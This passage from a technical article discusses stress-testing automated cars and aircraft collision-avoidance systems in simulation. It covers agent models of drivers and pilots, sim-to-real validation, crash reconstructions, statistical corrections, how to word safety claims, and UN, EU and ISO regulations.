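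Critics can object that the likelihood comes from the same agent model whose accuracy is in doubt. A search that favours likely paths rarely tests behaviour to which the model assigns low probability, and never tests behaviour to which it assigns zero probability, such as pilots ignoring advisories in the ACAS X study. The model's probabilities are also least reliable for dangerous behaviour.

Whether to rank failures by likelihood depends on the data behind the modelled behaviour. Where recordings show how often people do something, ranking by likelihood saves effort and loses little. For behaviour missing from the recordings, a low likelihood often reflects only the probability distribution the modeller chose. A tester can reserve some computing time for a search that ignores likelihood, then judge the failures it finds by whether people could behave that way and whether the system could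 have coped. Failures that meet both conditions deserve attention even if nobody can rank them.

### Checking every behaviour within limits

Set-based checking replaces the probability model with limits on what other agents can do. For a car with position x₀ and speed v₀ that can brake at up to b and accelerate at up to a, the possible positions after time t are

$$x_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2 \;\le\; x(t) \;\le\; x_0 + v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2,$$

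as long as the car has not stopped. If the tested car stays clear of this whole range at every moment, it can't collide with the other car, whatever that driver does within the limits.

Li and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a car that must give way before merging. The worst legal case is a car approaching on the main road at the speed limit while a vehicle beyond the merge point stands still. Suppose the merging car is 20 metres from that point at 10 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and can brake at 6 m/s². It arrives after 1.71 seconds at 13.4 m/s and then needs 15 metres to stop. With a speed limit of 20 m/s on the main road, it can merge safely only if the approaching car is at least 34.2 metres from the merge point and the stationary vehicle is at least 15 metres beyond that point. These distances do not include vehicle length.

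One calculation covers every legal speed of both vehicles without any driving data, but it doesn't cover speeding. At 25 m/s, the approaching car would travel the 34.2 metres in 1.37 seconds and reach the merge point first. The share of drivers who break the limit then becomes part of e, and the tester again needs data to estimate that share.

Agent models bounded only by physical limits would include speeding, but requiring a car to be safe against every movement they allow can make normal driving impossible. A pedestrian standing one metre from a car's path and able to move at 3 m/s could enter it in a third of a second. Even with no reaction delay, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 2 m/s or less. Cars would therefore have to pass people on the pavement at walking pace.

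Proving that complete driving software respects such limits is much harder than calculating one merge. Corso and colleagues note that formal verification can prove the absence of failures, but needs a mathematical model of the system and often can't handle large systems. Engineers can more easily verify a small safety controller that overrides the main software. The proof covers that controller, provided its sensors and brakes work as assumed.

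### When a pessimistic model bounds the risk

Testers sometimes assume exaggerated disturbances instead of measuring real ones. They argue that a system that is safe enough under exaggerated disturbances must be at least as safe in reality. Warner and colleagues rely on this argument when they treat their sensor-noise formula as an upper limit. The argument holds only if failures become more likely as disturbances grow, and if the disturbance model has the right correlation over time and omits no kind of disturbance.

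For Gaussian noise, the condition on size can be stated exactly. If every failing run would still fail after all its disturbances grew by the same factor, a larger standard deviation can never lower the failure probability. Software can break this condition. Suppose a tracking program discards position errors above 2 metres as obvious mistakes, ignores errors below 1 metre, and steers wrongly for those in between. If the real errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre, 27% of them cause wrong steering, compared with 15% in a "pessimistic" model with a standard deviation of 5 metres.

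Li and colleagues found that real driving software can pass a hard test but fail an easier one. They tested eight open autopilots at merges, lane changes and intersections, making the other vehicles progressively less threatening. Five of the eight failed an easier test despite passing a harder one. Apollo did so in 3.9% of its lane-change tests, and the four autopilots based on end-to-end AI models did so in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests, depending on the autopilot and scenario.

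Passing the worst case in simulation doesn't prove that an autopilot passes the milder cases, whereas a set-based proof covers them all. Any manoeuvre that is safe in the harder case would also be safe in the easier one, but the autopilot may choose a different, possibly unsafe manoeuvre when it has more room.

A model whose disturbances are too large on average can still underestimate the probability of failure if it leaves out the correlation between them. In the ten-step example, suppose the tester assumes independent disturbances with a standard deviation of 1.2, while the real ones have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive steps. The real failure probability is 1.6 × 10⁻³, but the model gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 42 times too low, because errors that persist in one direction add up while independent errors partly cancel. A safety requirement that limits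 the size of the error at each moment therefore also needs to limit how long the error can last.

Allowing larger errors of one kind also doesn't test for errors of another kind. A model of position noise, however wide, still gives the truck a position for the vehicle ahead. It leaves out cases where the sensor fails to detect the vehicle, reports it half a second late or confuses it with a bridge. Similarly, a driver model with exaggerated braking doesn't cover running a red light.

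A tester can check these conditions before relying on the bound. Rerunning the system at several noise levels shows whether failures become more common as the noise grows, and repeating the runs with correlations of, say, 0, 0.5 and 0.9 shows how much persistence matters. For kinds of error that the model leaves out, the tester needs to introduce them deliberately and estimate how often they occur.

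## Comparing simulated failures with real tests, crashes and incidents

Running a simulation with altered agent models shows what a system would do if people behaved differently. Only evidence from outside the simulator can show whether people do behave that way and whether the real system responds as the simulated one did. Testers have four main sources of such evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
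|---|---|---|
| Restaging a simulated failure on a test track | Whether the real vehicle fails too | How often people behave like the target on the track |
| Replaying recorded traffic | How the software first responds to real behaviour | What the other agents would have done if the tested system had acted differently |
| Reconstructing crashes and near-crashes | Whether the agent model can produce dangerous behaviour that really happened | How often it happens, unless someone also counted the uneventful encounters |
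| Monitoring in service | How often a behaviour occurs | Behaviour too rare to have appeared yet |

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. They distinguish false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not occur in reality, from false confidence, which arises when a simulation misses real failures. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The review also treats other road users as a separate component, because a single experiment can mix real and simulated parts. For example, a track test with a dummy pedestrian has real sensors and brakes but a scripted agent.

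### Restaging simulated failures on a track

In 2020, engineers repeated simulated tests of an automated car and a crossing pedestrian on a test track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one that ended in a collision. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, with no collisions. The car and the pedestrian followed similar but not identical paths in the two settings.

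Percentages like these can come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe tests. If 5 of 8 simulated failures recurred, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 24% to 91%. The remaining 6.7% of the safe tests are cases of false confidence. That figure describes the crossings chosen for the track, which were probably more demanding than most, so it doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

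A single restaging can easily mislead. Li and colleagues say an autopilot has determinacy if, when it completes a manoeuvre from one state, it also completes it from any intermediate state along the way. Most of the eight autopilots they tested lack this property, so a small difference in the starting position can change the result. If a car fails in 20% of restagings, the tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A pass also means little if the car could have passed without responding, for instance by driving at constant speed through a light that stayed green.

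Track tests that the car always passes provide little information about how severe its failures are. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) combined simulations with real tests of systems that protect pedestrians and cyclists. The car avoided the crash in every real test considered, so the researchers had no real collision speeds for correcting the simulated ones.

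Reproducing a simulated failure on a track does not test the agent model, even if the reproduction is exact. The test dummy repeats the simulated pedestrian's path, so the failure can recur in every run even if it would never happen on a road because no real person would walk that way.

### Finding out which part of the simulation is wrong

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared real tests of a small model car with simulated ones. The car drove around indoor tracks with stationary obstacles, and the researchers repeated the tests in a simulator built to match. They also ran two kinds of partly simulated test. In one, the real car drove on simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the data from the car's real sensors.

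They tested two driving systems. One uses a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The other has separate modules and detects obstacles with a depth sensor. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision or outside the lane.

| System and track | Real car | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
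| Modular system, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

With the same driving system, the same simulator gave false alarms on one track and missed real failures in another room. A single correction factor would therefore have been wrong in at least one of the two settings.

To find the cause, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard track, as it had in simulation, which suggests that perception caused the failures. The samples are small, and a split as uneven as 4 failures in 8 runs against none in 8 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The obstacles also never moved, so the study provides no evidence about models of other agents. A tester could adapt the method,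 however, by replacing the simulated driver with a recorded or live one and checking whether the failure disappears.

Comparing two simulators takes less work than testing on a track, but it can't show which simulator is right. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios in a simple simulator and a detailed one. They note that a scenario that is safe in the simple simulator may fail in the detailed one, and the reverse, and that search-based testing uses most of its computing time on scenarios that are not critical. The two simulators could therefore agree on most scenarios overall but agree poorly on the ones that AST searches for.

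### When recorded traffic stops being valid

Log replay runs the system under test through a recorded drive, with every other road user following its recorded path. Like other scripted agents, these road users stop being realistic once the tested car drives differently from the recorded car.

If the tested car brakes at 2 m/s² where the recorded car kept its speed, it is 1 metre behind the recorded position after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three. If another driver in the recording merged just behind the recorded car, the tested car may by then be in that space, and the replayed driver will hit the car. Most real drivers would have waited, so the collision is a false alarm.

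Replay can also hide a failure. A recorded pedestrian may have stayed on the kerb because the recorded car was approaching fast. If the tested car slows down, a real pedestrian might think it is yielding and start to cross, but the replayed one stays on the kerb. The tested car could then speed up again without the test showing that it might have hit someone.

Testers can still use replay to check what the software detects and how it first responds. They should log how far the tested car strays from the recorded car's position and set a limit beforehand, such as one metre. Beyond that limit, the simulator can switch the other road users to reactive models, but the result then depends on those models again.

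### What near-crashes show about driver models

Crash reconstruction often uses replay too, with one driver's behaviour changed. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) used this method in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* to test the two reference drivers that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping uses as a standard of careful and competent driving.

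The data came from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving in the United States over two years. The researchers used 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in and the driver behind had to brake. They

1. reconstructed the other car's path by marking its position in the video, and corrected the distances with radar where it was available;
2. removed the human driver's braking, so that the car behind kept a constant speed;
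3. let each reference driver decide when and how hard to brake, while the other car followed its recorded path.

One reference driver generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three of the 38 cases. Its rules help to explain why. It detects a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, waits 1.15 seconds, and then brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. If the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 m/s, it does not brake until the gap has shrunk to 20 metres. The other reference driver generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it is too sensitive to sideways movement.

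Every human driver in the near-crashes avoided crashing, so an accurate model of the average driver might crash in a few of them. But this selection probably doesn't explain three crashes in 38 events. Only three of the 685 events the researchers started with were crashes (0.4%), and at that rate 38 events would contain about 0.2 crashes.

The choice of reference driver affects whether a tester judges an AST failure avoidable. A tester who uses the late-braking driver may excuse a system that should have done better, while one who uses the early-braking driver may fault the same system in a situation that most people could not have handled.

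Bärgman, Åkerberg Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, show that the driver model can also change how much a safety system appears to help. They reconstructed 34 real rear-end crashes and simulated them with forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking added to the car behind. The share of crashes that the warning prevented differed greatly between driver models built on different ideas, but only slightly between similar ones. The driver model had little effect on the result for automatic braking.

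A warning prevents a crash only if the driver responds in time. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s², and the warning sounds when the vehicle is 37.5 metres away. A driver who takes one second to respond stops with about 6 metres to spare. A driver who takes two seconds hits the vehicle at about 11 m/s. Automatic braking at the same point would prevent the crash in both cases. Bärgman and colleagues varied the driver model, which in effect measured how much each safety system depends on human behaviour.

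Reconstructed events also include kinds of crash that ordinary driving data lack. Researchers generated artificial rear-end crashes from recordings of uneventful driving and compared them with German in-depth crash records. The impact speeds differed substantially. The artificial crashes also included far fewer cases of a driver catching up with slower traffic at high speed, because the recordings mostly show cars already following one another. An agent model fitted to such recordings may have the same gap.

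### How pilots respond to resolution advisories

Aviation has monitoring data on one of the most important assumptions in its simulations. The standard pilot model assumes that pilots respond to a resolution advisory within five seconds and then accelerate vertically at 0.25 g. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski report that pilots followed only 38% of advisories over nine million flight hours in Europe. In response to another 58%, pilots either flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the advisory.

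IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers from the international controllers' federation, reports that pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the advisory in 34% of cases. That leaves about 24% in which they neither followed nor opposed it.

Measured compliance depends on how and when analysts score the response. Radar altitudes are imprecise, so *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* allows a margin of 300 feet per minute either side of the required vertical rate. Compliance had improved markedly by 12 seconds after the advisory, though pilots were still not following almost a third of advisories correctly. Many of the pilots who failed the early check were therefore late, so an agent model should not treat them as refusing to comply.

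Suppose a pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before two aircraft pass each other. Starting from level flight, a pilot who follows the standard model gains about 460 feet by then, while one who starts after 12 seconds gains about 290 feet. If one pilot climbs as instructed and the other, told to descend, climbs at the same rate instead, the advisories add no separation. The model therefore needs separate probabilities for late responses and opposite manoeuvres.

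A simulation that assumes full compliance could greatly underestimate the collision risk. For example, suppose that 1% of encounters end in a near mid-air collision if the pilot follows the advisory and 10% do if the pilot doesn't. The simulation would estimate a rate of 1%, but with 38% compliance the actual rate would be 6.6%.

Replacing full compliance with an average compliance rate doesn't fully solve the problem, because pilots respond more often in some encounters than in others. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss note that the usual pilot models treat all encounters equally. They are concerned that these models underestimate the risk where pilots are least likely to respond. They used radar recordings to build a model in which the probability of a response depends on the encounter.

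Suppose mild and severe encounters are equally common, and pilots comply in 80% of mild encounters and 20% of severe ones. When pilots do not comply, the risk of a near mid-air collision is 1% in mild encounters and 10% in severe ones. Non-compliance then leads to a near mid-air collision in 4.1% of all encounters. A model that applies the average compliance rate of 50% to both kinds of encounter gives 2.75%, so it misses about a third of these near mid-air collisions even though its overall compliance rate is correct.

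*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) found that some aircraft fly in core European airspace with TCAS switched off or set to give only traffic alerts, so they cannot issue resolution advisories. A simulation should sample this setting for each aircraft at the start of an encounter rather than treat it as a delay in the pilot's response.

### Three incidents and the models they call for

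On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reported that an air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend and that TCAS issued an advisory to climb a few seconds later. The crew continued to descend, while the cargo jet's crew followed their own TCAS advisory to descend.

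An agent model in which pilots ignore advisories at random would produce some opposite manoeuvres, but too few in dangerous encounters. Controllers and TCAS react to the same developing conflict, so their contradictory instructions tend to arrive at about the same time. To produce the accident at a realistic rate, the model must include a controller who issues instructions without knowing about the advisory and a pilot who chooses which of the two to follow. Safety guidance describes other events in which crews manoeuvred against an advisory to follow a controller.

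On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

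To reproduce the crash, a pedestrian model would have had to include people who cross away from crosswalks, some of them with bicycles. A simple random model could have generated the pedestrian's path. But a simulator that gives the software a pedestrian's position with some added noise, as in the AST crosswalk study, would have missed the failure because the object would always have been labeled correctly. The search would also have had to vary the object's classification over time, or the simulator would have had to run the real perception software.

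In April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles the following month, saying it could wrongly predict the movement of another car approaching from the side. An agent model can expose this kind of fault only if it includes drivers who pull out, hesitate or stop partway. A model that fixes each driver's intention for the whole encounter would leave out drivers who change their minds. The simulation also has to include the real prediction software, because the fault is a mismatch between what the other driver does and what the software predicts.

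In all three cases, the agent model would have needed to represent an unusual movement, and also what that movement depended on or how the tested system interpreted it.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real tests are expensive, but a few of them can correct a large set of simulations if the tester runs the same scenarios in both. The difference between the paired results shows how far the simulator is off. A control variate makes use of this: it is a quantity, here the simulated result, whose average the tester already knows well and which rises and falls with the quantity of interest. The corrected estimate is

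$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_n + \beta\left(\bar X_N - \bar X_n\right),$$

where Ȳₙ is the average real result in n paired runs, X̄ₙ the average simulated result in the same runs, and X̄_N the average over all N simulated runs. With β = 1, the formula simply adds the average paired difference to the simulated average.

Suppose that in 10,000 simulated cut-ins, the smallest gap between the two cars averages 8.0 metres. The tester draws 20 of them at random and restages them on a track. For these 20, the smallest gap averages 8.4 metres in simulation and 6.9 metres on the track. The track gaps are 1.5 metres smaller on average, so the corrected estimate for all cut-ins is 8.0 − 1.5 = 6.5 metres. The track average alone would have been too optimistic, because the 20 scenarios happened to be slightly easier than the rest.

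The pairing also reduces the uncertainty. If the track gaps have a standard deviation of 2 metres and the paired differences have one of 0.6 metres, the standard error falls from 0.45 metres for the track average to 0.13 metres for the corrected estimate. Without simulation, the tester would need about 220 track runs to reach this precision. With the best choice of β and very many simulated runs, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results, so a simulator whose results are uncorrelated with the real ones gives no improvement.

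The error may differ between scenarios, so Huang, Arief and colleagues estimate it as a function of the scenario in *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018). They rank the sources of evidence from least to most credible, for example simulation, a track test with virtual traffic, and a road test. They fit a statistical surface to the results from the least credible source and a separate one to the difference between each source and the next, then add the surfaces.

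In one of their mathematical examples, the crudest model gives 0.7 at a point where the true value is 1, and about 0.59 at another where the true value is about 0.37. An average correction would improve neither prediction by much, because the errors have opposite signs. The method can also be used to choose where to test next, by dividing the information a test is likely to provide by its cost. In SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues make a similar choice between simulators. They train a classifier to predict where the simple and detailed simulators will agree, and use the detailed one elsewhere. On average, this found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as using that simulator alone.

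For rare failures, paired runs are much better at correcting false alarms than at ruling out false confidence. Let a be the share of simulated failures that recur in reality and b the share of simulated safe runs that fail in reality. Then

$$P_{\text{corrected}} = a\,P_{\text{sim}} + b\,(1-P_{\text{sim}}).$$

Suppose the simulated failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and 5 of 8 simulated failures recur when restaged in real tests. Failures found in simulation then contribute about 6 × 10⁻⁷ to the real failure probability. The rest comes from runs that are safe in simulation but fail in reality, and it depends almost entirely on how often such runs fail. If 300 of these safe runs are restaged without a failure, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is still 1%, which is 10,000 times the simulated failure probability.

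The tester can do better by measuring how close each run came to failure. In the cut-in example, the track gap was on average 1.5 metres smaller than the simulated gap, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. A simulated gap of 2 metres could easily become a collision on the track, but a gap of 5 metres would become one only if the difference were almost six standard deviations above average. Real tests are therefore most useful for simulated near misses. This reasoning assumes that the differences are not heavy-tailed, which 20 runs cannot confirm.

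A paired correction also covers only the parts that were real in the paired runs. If the car on the track met a remote-controlled target that followed the simulated path, the correction accounts for errors in how the simulator models the car's brakes and sensors, but the probability of that path still comes from the agent model.

### Estimating behaviour that nobody has seen yet

Monitoring provides the missing frequencies, and can even give an estimate of how common unseen behaviour is. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of types that observers have seen exactly once:

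$$\hat P_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here N is the total number of observations and N₁ the number of types seen once. If type k has probability p_k, the expected values are

$$\mathbb{E}[N_1] = \sum_k N p_k (1-p_k)^{N-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[P_{\text{unseen}}] = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{N}.$$

For rare types, the two sums differ by almost exactly a factor of N. Suppose there are 1,000 odd behaviours, each with a probability of one in a million. In 10,000 encounters, an observer would see about ten of them once and almost none twice. Ten divided by 10,000 is 0.1%, which is roughly the combined probability of the 990 behaviours not seen.

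Suppose a company classifies 20,000 encounters and finds 14 types of behaviour that each occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next encounter contains a new type is 14/20,000, or 0.07%. If five other types each occurred twice, the approximate 95% range is 0.02% to 0.12%. If the system failed in 1% of encounters with unseen behaviour, such encounters would add about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability per encounter, which is more than a simulated estimate of 10⁻⁶.

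To estimate the share of encounters that the agent model omits, the tester adds the unseen share to the share of observed encounters that the model cannot produce. If the model cannot produce 30 of the 20,000 observed encounters (0.15%) and the unseen share is 0.07%, the total is 0.22%.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and come from the same traffic as future ones. A road closure that causes 50 drivers to make the same strange turn is closer to one observation than to 50. Drivers in another city can behave in ways that counts from the first city don't predict. The estimate also assumes that the observer always notices unusual behaviour. If the vehicle saves a recording only after hard braking, the data omit strange behaviour that it handled without braking hard.

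The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides behaviour into types. If every encounter is its own type, N₁ equals N and the estimate is 100%. With only two types, "normal" and "other", the estimate soon falls to zero. The analyst should therefore define the types before counting, based on differences that could affect the tested system. For example, a pedestrian's coat colour might matter to a camera but not to a model of walking.

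### Putting new behaviour into the agent model

When monitoring or an incident reveals behaviour the agent model can't produce, the tester should add the mechanism behind it to the model. If the tester copied only the recorded path, the system could pass by handling just that path. The search should be able to vary when the behaviour starts, how long it lasts and how the agent responds to the tested system. The new model should also be able to reproduce the original event without assigning it an implausibly low likelihood.

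The frequency of a behavior seen in an incident should be estimated from all monitored encounters, including uneventful ones. One occurrence in 20,000 encounters is weak evidence of the rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 790,000 to one in 3,600. The tester can rerun AST at both ends of this range, and if the ranking changes, it is unsettled. If the company began counting only because of the incident, it should leave that incident out of the count, or the estimated rate will be too high.

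The tester then repeats the search with the current version of the system and rechecks the agent model's realism against encounters that were not used to revise it. Earlier failures also need new likelihood scores, because a behaviour that once seemed negligible may now make some of them much more likely.

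## Writing and reviewing a safety claim based on stress tests

Regulators and managers usually see a summary of the tests, which can easily overstate what the tests support. Reports on stress tests contain four kinds of claim, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: this failure happens in the simulator | A recording that replays to the same failure, with the software version, starting situation and disturbances or seeds | Whether people behave that way, and how often |
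| Ranking: this is the most likely failure under the stated agent model | The likelihood formula, and several different searches that found nothing likelier | Failures that every search missed, and the total failure probability |
| Model rate: the system fails this often under the model | Random simulation or importance sampling, with a sampling interval | Errors in the agent model and the simulator |
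| Service rate: the system fails this often in real use | A model rate, an estimate of the model error, the frequency of each kind of encounter, real tests and monitoring | Behaviour too rare to have appeared yet, and later changes in traffic |

A tester can use random simulation to establish how often failures occur under the model without identifying the most likely one. A claim about which failure is most likely should normally say "the most likely failure found", because the search may have missed a likelier one. In the trucking study by Warner and colleagues, a second search found much likelier collisions than AST did under the same noise model.

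A search that finds no failure doesn't establish a failure rate. If 3,000 random runs contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability under the model is about 1 in 1,000. That limit doesn't apply to 3,000 AST runs, because the search doesn't draw them at random from the model.

### How a report slips from one claim to another

Suppose a company tests how its automated car responds when other drivers cut in on a motorway. Its report contains these five sentences:

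1. In simulation, the car hit a vehicle that cut in and braked hard.
2. This is the car's most likely collision.
3. The car collides in 2 of every million cut-ins.
4. With one cut-in every 10 miles, the car will have one such collision every 5 million miles.
5. Human drivers crash about once every million miles, so the car is five times as safe.

Sentence 1 is an existence claim, which a replay can confirm. Sentence 2 leaves out the agent model and the possibility of search error. Sentence 3 doesn't follow from sentence 2, because the most likely failure does not determine the total probability of failure. If the number comes from importance sampling, it is a failure rate under the model, and the sentence should mention the model.

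Sentence 4 turns the model rate into a forecast for real roads. If real drivers varied their braking 20% more than the model assumes, and the effect were as large as in the earlier ten-step example, the car would have one such collision every 135,000 miles. Sentence 5 compares one type of collision with all crashes by human drivers, although the car may also hit pedestrians or run off the road.

A reviewer can catch most of these slips by asking what each number is a rate of, which agent model produced it and which software version it describes.

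### What a reviewable report contains

A reviewer needs enough detail to repeat the tests and challenge their assumptions. For the cut-in example, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| System and conditions | Software version 4.2, on motorways in dry daylight; any contact counts as a failure |
| Agent model and data | A driver model fitted to 12,000 recorded cut-ins by 9,000 drivers |
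| Known omissions | Drivers who cut in and then stop, as happened in 6 of the recordings |
| Search | Two algorithms, with all settings and runs, including those that found nothing |
| Sampling error | 2 collisions per million cut-ins, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Model error from limited data | 0.7 to 6 per million when the company refits the model to resampled recordings |
| Alternative model | 30 per million if inattention lasts for several seconds |
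| Real-world comparison | 7 of 10 simulated collisions recurred on a track, and 1 of 20 simulated near misses became a collision |
| Conditions that reopen the claim | New software, new operating conditions, or traffic that differs from the model |

The report should state sampling error and model error separately. Ten times as many simulations would narrow the sampling interval to about 1.9 to 2.1 per million, but the alternative model would still give about 30. The company shouldn't average the two estimates to get 16 per million, because doing so would assume that both models are equally credible, and nothing in the example supports that.

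The report should estimate how much each known omission could matter. For example, drivers stopped after 0.05% of the recorded cut-ins. If the car collides in 4 of 200 tests (2%) that force this behaviour, this behaviour adds about 10 collisions per million cut-ins, five times the rate under the main model. Both percentages come from only a few events, so the report should also include their ranges.

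The conditions for reopening the claim should cover its assumptions as well as collisions. If the company's cars experience 1,000 cut-ins a day, a rate of 2 collisions per million cut-ins means one collision every 500 days on average. A driver cuts in and then stops about once every two days, so monitoring would reveal an error in that frequency much sooner. The company should decide in advance how large a change reopens the claim and whether the cars stay on the road during the new analysis.

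### Weak and corrected wording

A weak version of the claim might read:

> Adaptive stress testing shows that the car collides in only 2 of every million cut-ins.

A corrected version would be:

> Software version 4.2 collided in an estimated 2 per million simulated motorway cut-ins in dry daylight (95% sampling interval 1.7 to 2.3). We estimated this using importance sampling and a driver model fitted to 12,000 recorded cut-ins. A second model, with longer periods of inattention, gave 30 per million. Neither model includes drivers who cut in and then stop, which could add about 10 per million. We do not claim a collision rate in service.

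The corrected version attributes the estimate to importance sampling rather than AST. It also drops "only", because that word implies that the rate is acceptable without naming a standard.

### What the new UN rules require

The United Nations has prepared two closely related sets of rules for automated driving that differ in legal status. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026. *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each participating country then brings such a regulation into national law through its own process.

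The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval under a separate agreement. It was still a draft in October 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it becomes binding after six months unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object. Any country that rejects it is not bound.

Both texts rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case than on fixed pass marks, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The wording of the manufacturer's claims therefore matters, because an assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports them.

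The rules on simulation credibility are detailed but do not specify how accurate a simulation must be. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, criticised the draft global regulation as "extremely prescriptive" because some of its simulation rules covered the qualifications of individual staff. It also objected that the draft set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the set of models and programs used for virtual tests). That documentation would be a natural place to list the behaviours that the agent model omits.

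A table in an annex to the draft approval regulation lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. This can help a tester decide what to include in an agent model, but AST also needs an estimate of how likely each behaviour is. A manufacturer could include every listed behaviour and still rank the failures wrongly if those estimates are wrong.

In April 2026, the European Commission proposed adding to the accompanying guidance that tests should represent a sufficiently broad range of real behaviour by other road users (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The proposal also encourages manufacturers to justify their number of participants statistically, so it seems to concern tests with people more than tests with simulated drivers. Both standards would also be sensible for the recordings used to build an agent model.

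SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that assessors could identify situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request further tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would help catch omitted behaviour, because an outside assessor may think of something the manufacturer did not.

The guidance was unfinished in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) lists its next discussion for November 2026 and its possible adoption for March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved. A manufacturer reporting a failure probability most needs guidance on these points.

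### EU rules and ISO standards

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is in force. It sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. Its annex on credibility covers what the simulation can do, how accurate and correct it is, who is competent to use it and whether it suits its purpose. The annex gives interaction between road users as an example of what to validate in the environment model. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on assessing simulation credibility.

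*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the credibility criteria unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. While parking, a car must avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its direction of travel, including those that cut in or cross its path.

This is an absolute requirement, so it doesn't matter how often a behaviour occurs, but limits on behaviour still matter. If a pedestrian steps out 3 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 6 m/s², the car can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 22 km/h, even with an instant response. A manufacturer therefore has to decide how suddenly someone might appear, and justify that assumption.

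Two ISO standards from 2022 provide methods for building the wider safety argument. One of them, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm cannot handle a situation. It distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones and requires evidence that the remaining risk from both is acceptable. Behaviour that an agent model omits can belong to either group, depending on whether the tester knows about it, so a list of omissions covers only the known part.

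ISO 34502 describes how to test automated driving with scenarios. It groups difficulties by whether they affect perception, traffic or vehicle control, and focuses on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Testers can use traffic data to choose foreseeable ranges for quantities such as the speed and distance of a cut-in. AST also needs probabilities within those ranges, because two models with the same limits can assign very different probabilities to hard braking.

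### The role of simulation in accepting ACAS X

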